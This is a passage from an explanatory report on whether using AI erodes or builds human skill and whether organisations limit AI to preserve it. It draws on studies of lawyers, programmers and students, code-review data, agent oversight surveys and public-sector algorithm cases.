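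After three months, the lawyers reviewed and corrected a patent application without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, so using it seems to have improved their judgement. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, more of them scored well and more scored badly. The researchers suspect that people need some expertise before they can learn from an AI's suggestions. In an interview for Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

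This trial gives little support to that warning, though it may be right. Only 24 junior lawyers took the test without AI, and only seven of them came from the group that had worked without it, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). A simple comparison of 17 people with seven has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors did, or lost by the same amount. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the trial, and Google paid for it and supplied the AI.

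Some beginners have learned from using AI in legal work. Midwest Frontier AI describes a University of Minnesota trial in which about 100 law students wrote a memo drawing together legal sources. Those who had used AI for the memo did better on a later task that required applying the same principles without it. When everyone used AI to revise their work at a later stage, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse.

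Yao followed people for much longer, using the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among most users, those who showed these signs more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs went with a rating gain about 6% smaller than average.

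There was no clear link of this kind among programmers who had qualified for international contests that ban AI. In one of the contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern were on teams that did somewhat better. Yao thinks the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to avoid practising, leaving those who use it to practise. But the shift could also reflect growing skill, since programmers solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve. The link with better team results was weaker among people who had started before AI assistants existed, which supports Yao's explanation but doesn't prove it.

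### When AI teaches

The best-supported condition for learning with AI is that it helps people work out an answer instead of giving it to them. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly chose some learners to steer towards using AI this way. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't improve their exam results, so an employer can't count on written guidelines to help beginners learn.

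In one trial, about seven students had AI do the work for them, and their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students who worked without it. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they did no better than that comparison group. But a finished answer can also teach if the learner studies it. People learning to write cover letters have improved as much from reading an AI-revised letter as from practising with the AI.

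It also seems sensible for learners to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as Caosun and Aral's analyst would by writing her own draft, but there is less evidence for this. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), all the students attempted problems with an AI before they were taught the material, so the trial can't show whether attempting them first helped. Akgun and Toker then randomly assigned the students either to regular sessions of recalling what they had learned or to studying with AI as they liked. Over seven weeks, the students who practised recall did better. This suggests that people remember more if they have to produce answers themselves, but they may not have to do so at the start, since the Minnesota students used AI from the outset and still learned.

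Feedback probably matters too. A support agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, and a Go player can compare a move with the program's and then see who wins. A student who copies a solution learns only that it was right. Tsipursky suggests this may be why the support agents learned and the maths students didn't, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

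Finally, people have to want the skill. In Contractor and Reyes's model of their experiment, a student lets the AI write the essay if it would improve enough on the student's own, and students who value knowledge more require a bigger improvement. Their students earned a ticket in a prize draw for each correct test answer, and Go and chess players have to compete without a computer, but Shen and Tamkin's programmers got the same $150 even if they learned nothing. None of these trials changed only the reward, which would be useful to test because employers can easily change it. A trainee whose boss sees only finished drafts has good reason to let the AI write them, but having to defend each draft without AI would give the trainee a reason to understand it.

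### From a quiz to a career

Spending an hour with a new library is very different from learning a profession. A programmer who needed Trio every day would probably learn it within weeks, with or without AI. Trainees who use AI may also handle more cases. Someone who learns 30% less from each case but handles 50% more cases learns slightly more in total. Shen and Tamkin's participants didn't save enough time for that, but people in other jobs might.

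Participants in Shen and Tamkin's study used a chat assistant and had to read its answers and put the code in place themselves. Programmers now often use AI that completes whole tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from that, because they have less to do themselves.

School exams also differ from professional work, because they mostly set problems like those students have practised, with answers a teacher can mark. A professional has to judge which of several reasonable options is better, and whether the AI's suggestion is wrong. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come fairly close to testing that kind of judgement, and the AI group fell furthest behind on them. The patent lawyers' review comes closer still, but too few junior lawyers took part to show what happened to them.

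The support agents' experience probably overstates how much beginners would learn in jobs that depend on judgement, because the agents found out within minutes whether a reply had worked. A new hiring manager at the retailer waits months to learn whether a supervisor was a good choice. If the AI ranks candidates without giving reasons, the manager could follow its rankings for years and learn very little about choosing people.

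All of these trials also gave beginners a task and varied the help they got, but at work, beginners may never be given the task. Yao describes Beane's research on surgical trainees, who used to learn by assisting at operations. When hospitals brought in surgical robots, the senior surgeon at the controls needed less help, so the trainees got less practice. Some found their own ways to learn, but asking better questions couldn't replace the practice they had lost.

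## Do organisations restrict AI to protect human skill?

A few organisations keep some work from AI so that people get more practice, mainly pilots and junior staff. Many more have people check the AI's work because it is sometimes wrong, and some firms have cut back even on these checks to get more out of the AI.

### What would count as evidence

A firm may make a person approve an AI's work because the AI is weak, rather than to protect anyone's effort or skill. Better evidence of protection would be a firm that restricts an AI which already does better than its staff, in work where the staff still add something and try harder when more depends on them. A firm that turned down a more capable AI at the same price would be stronger evidence still. It would also help if the firm said it wanted to keep people attentive or in practice, although firms don't always give their real reasons.

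Athey and colleagues' model predicts that firms will lift restrictions as the AI approaches perfection. Lifting them is weak evidence that a firm was protecting skill, because a firm worried only about mistakes would do the same. The timing of people's work is better evidence. An employer worried about mistakes has someone check the AI's output afterwards, whereas one worried about skill has people do some of the work first, or without the AI.

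| Why the firm limits the AI | What people do | Does the limit remain once the AI is better than the staff? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes mistakes | Check its output | Only where people still catch mistakes that matter |
| The law, or fear of being sued | Approve the decision | Yes, until the law changes |
| Managers like being in control | Make the final choice | Yes |
| People try harder when they have the final say | Prepare, then make the final choice | Yes, until the AI is good enough to do without their effort |
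| People need practice | Do some cases first or alone | Yes, for as long as the firm wants the skill |

Even a rule that people must work out their own answer before seeing the AI's doesn't prove that a firm wants to protect skill, since combining the two separate answers can give more accurate results.

### Who checks the AI, and why

In September 2026, AI wrote 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of changes needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote core parts, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but "humans remain involved".

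The 88% figure measures how much human help the AI got, not whether its use was restricted. A rule that people must approve everything would also cover the other 12%, and Google seems to have such a rule. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review the code the AI generates. The AI's share of Google's new code rose to that 75% from 25% in October 2024, so the company has hardly been holding the AI back.

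*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in an interview that Google will never fully drop human oversight. The promise is probably about safety, because a firm that kept people in charge only to keep them making an effort would want to hand over control once the AI was good enough.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give a much fuller account of firms' reasons in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and were in use or on trial. In 68% of these systems, the AI took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Nearly three quarters relied on people to judge whether the results were right.

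The teams restricted AI for practical reasons. The AI's plans were unpredictable, harder tasks produced more errors, and few tasks had a quick way to check an answer. A team working on insurance, for instance, might learn of a mistake only from a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Some teams had a second AI score each answer. They sent the low-scoring answers to experts, who also reviewed a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

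Pan and colleagues don't report any team that limited its AI so that staff would keep practising their skills. This is only weak evidence that firms don't care about skill, because the researchers interviewed engineers, and someone else would more likely set a training policy. The interviews also date from 2025, and firms have probably given newer models more freedom since.

In some workplaces, employees seem to decide for themselves how closely to check AI's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, who could give more than one answer. About 52% said they checked the result once the AI had finished, 31% reviewed its changes step by step, and 40% let it run with little active monitoring. A quarter said their attention was limited or had declined over time. An employer that wanted to protect employees' attention would presumably not leave the amount of checking up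 to them.

People may also keep decisions because they make them better than AI does. *Atria Dawn* (2026) uses 769 task records from 56 participants to describe how a team built a new AI model with the help of AI. The AI often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. The paper attributes this to experienced researchers still being able to judge which ideas are worth trying before any results are in. That is a reason to use human judgement now, but it doesn't show that anyone was trying to preserve it. Participants also said that about a third of the completed tasks would have been infeasible without AI under the same constraints, which means the team had no human fallback to keep in practice for those tasks.

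### Do firms choose a weaker AI than they could have?

There is little sign that organisations restrict AI to protect human skill. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed commercial models. Engineers tested the most powerful models they could get and chose whichever did the job best. They considered the running costs negligible compared with the wages of doctors or senior engineers. The other three teams used open models for reasons such as saving money on large volumes of work or obeying rules against sharing sensitive data.

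Some teams kept older models running after better ones came out, because a new model could break the instructions and tests they had built around the old one. Many also confined a capable AI to a fixed sequence of steps even though it could have planned the job itself. Pan and colleagues describe this as trading capability for control. These firms held AI back to get predictable results, and none of them is a clear example of Athey and colleagues' "unreliable" type, in which a firm deliberately uses a weaker AI to keep its people alert.

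### Firms that push people to use more AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on how much AI they could use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by completed code changes per engineer per month. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

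The company reached its target after ten months, but its reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of code changes roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. In most software firms, a colleague reads each change before it is added to the codebase, which catches mistakes and helps people learn the code.

| Share of code changes with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
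| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate how much code people stopped reading. For every 1,000 changes at the start, there were about 3,100 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 110 to about 990, while the number with a written comment from a person rose from about 390 to about 650. Reviewers as a group were doing more careful work than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

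The company in the study gave much of the reviewing to another AI and eventually let some changes through with automatic approval. To protect its reviewers' attention, it could instead have slowed the AI down or moved more people into reviewing. Its choice may have been right, since the share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise. However, that measure misses problems that build up slowly, and the study didn't test whether developers could still work without AI.

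He and colleagues treat the company as an unusually favourable case for AI, so it is weak evidence about the average firm. But other firms have also pushed their staff to use AI. According to the same paper, Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well, and Coinbase fired engineers for not adopting AI coding tools.

People are also reviewing less in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among people the paper calls "fleet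 operators", who apparently run many AI systems at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30%.

At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other changes in the same month. In both studies, people had more code to read than they could manage, which seems to explain the drop in review better than greater trust in the AI does. This differs from the effort crowd-out in Athey and colleagues' model, where people search less because the AI has probably found the answer already.

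### Rules meant to protect skill

The clearest example of limiting automation to protect skill comes from aviation, although autopilots are much older than today's AI. In a 2013 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. The agency warned that constant use of automatic systems doesn't reinforce manual flying skills and could leave pilots less able to recover quickly when something goes wrong.

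This guidance meets most of the tests. Autopilots do very well on ordinary flights, pilots are still needed when autopilots fail, and the regulator gave protecting skill as its reason. But the guidance was advisory, and it came from a regulator rather than an airline. An airline bears only part of the cost of an accident, so it may have too little reason to keep its pilots in practice unless someone prompts it.

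Shell, the oil company, has a similar rule for office work. According to Singh and colleagues, who cite Boston Consulting Group, Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. Delos' *AI Skill Atrophy*, a software vendor's blog post, adds that these employees must also test their assumptions and produce their own first analysis before using AI to refine it.

The rule applies to the people with the most to learn and makes them work first, much as Caosun and Aral suggested for the analyst's draft. It may also give Shell better answers, because people who have already thought about a problem can better judge the AI's answer. Delos reports that staff are asking better questions and moving faster towards independent work, but it gives no figures.

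Singh and colleagues, drawing on work by Keren and colleagues, list other measures that institutions use. Some set aside places without AI or grant access in stages. Others require people to handle a minimum number of cases alone before they can use AI, or to commit to a judgement before consulting it. For example, a hospital could have each junior radiologist read a set number of scans before switching the AI on. Singh and colleagues don't say how common these measures are.

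These rules mostly reserve some practice for people and let the AI do the rest. A pilot who flies one approach by hand can use the autopilot for the next, and Shell's junior staff get the AI's help after making their own attempt. Athey and colleagues' retailer, by contrast, gives the manager the final say on every vacancy. The rules are therefore evidence that some organisations limit AI to protect skill, but not that anyone withholds decision authority from a better AI to make people try harder.

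### What executives say

In June 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed about 70 senior executives around the world. Half said critical skills were eroding in their organisations, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). Only one company in ten had a plan for this, and one in three had never discussed it. BCG's *When Everyone Uses AI Companies Risk Critical Skills* (2026) gives judgement and decision-making the highest deskilling risk score of all the skills in the survey.

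The survey is small. Even if the executives were a random sample of employers, which is unlikely, the figure of one half would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. They were also giving their impressions, and an executive may have little idea what staff can still do without AI. BCG has a commercial interest in finding that deskilling is common and that few companies have dealt with it. Its research arm, the BCG Henderson Institute, blames deskilling on how organisations build governance, workflows and culture around AI, and BCG sells advice on how to do that.

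Taken at face value, the survey still suggests that few firms restrict AI to protect skill. If 35 of 70 executives saw skills eroding and seven companies had a plan, then at least 28 of those 35 had none. A plan needn't involve using less AI, though David Martin, who leads BCG's work on people and organisation, recommends that people take a week off from it every quarter. That isn't much practice, but it would serve as the kind of regular test that Caosun and Aral propose.

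Some companies without a plan may have considered the problem and decided, like the patient department head in Caosun and Aral's model, that the early gains are worth the later loss. Others may see deskilling as a future problem. Singh and colleagues report that more than 60% of the business leaders in BCG's survey expected it to become a real threat within three to five years.

### Mistakes, law and the wish to be in charge

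The simpler explanation for most human checks is that the AI makes mistakes, and some of them are damaging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) bases its case for human oversight on errors that are damaging or irreversible. It argues that people have to supervise the AI while it works, because checking only its output misses some of these errors.

A firm that worries only about errors may still involve people a great deal. *READY or Not* (2026) offers a method for a firm to set the reliability it needs from the whole process and then find the cheapest amount of human review that achieves it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from that paper in which two AI systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach 76% reliability, however, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one system and 29.6% with the other.

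The first system therefore needs about a third more human review, perhaps because it gives less warning when an answer is doubtful. If two firms have equally accurate AI, one may do more checking only because its AI's mistakes are harder to find. An outsider might wrongly conclude that this firm cares more about its people's skills.

It is harder to judge how often organisations keep people involved because of the law. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But the question was about building AI systems, so the answers don't show why a firm wants a person to approve decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A European lender may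 therefore keep a person involved in refusing loans, whatever it thinks about protecting human skill. If it only wants to comply, it has little reason to care whether that person stays skilled, as long as their involvement is more than a formality.

Managers may also keep decisions because they like making them. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, on hiring and forecasting, to measure how willing participants were to delegate decisions to an AI and, separately, to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both outperformed them. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person.

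Distrust of machines therefore can't be the main reason for their reluctance, and a general wish to decide for themselves is a better explanation. The principals in Fehr and colleagues' card game also kept decisions at a cost to themselves. They were individuals in a laboratory, whereas a company has owners and rivals who may punish it for expensive habits. But managers often have a say in whether AI takes over their own decisions, and preserving human judgement sounds like a better reason to refuse than wanting to choose. That reason would be more believable if the firm also required regular practice without the AI.

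### Restricting people instead

An organisation that trusts the AI more than its staff can restrict the staff instead, and some evidence supports doing so. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test gave each applicant one of three ratings, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Managers who more often chose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one hired workers who left sooner.

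If those managers had mostly known something the test missed, their exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. A firm in that position could gain by allowing fewer exceptions.

The retailer should take this seriously, but it doesn't settle the argument about effort. All the managers in the comparison had the final say, so it shows the harm from their exceptions but not how much less carefully they would have looked at applicants without that authority. In the example with the 80% AI, the retailer did better overall even though the manager often overruled a better suggestion. The 15 firms also don't show that employers knowingly accept some worse decisions in return for more effort. They let managers overrule a test that often did better, but they may not have known that it did.

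Some public bodies have discouraged people from overruling an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article in the trade publication People Managing People that draws on a brief by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a case in Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined the support they received. Advisers could change the category, but had too many cases and too little training to do so properly. Some local managers discouraged changes and others banned them, because each change attracted attention from higher up.

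In Spain, police officers use a system called VioGén to rate the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases. An external audit found that they followed its recommendation 95% of the time. That figure doesn't show whether they had good reason to trust the system or had stopped forming their own view. Spain had formally left the decision with a person, so a survey that asked only who had the right to decide would have counted the police among the organisations that keep decisions from AI.
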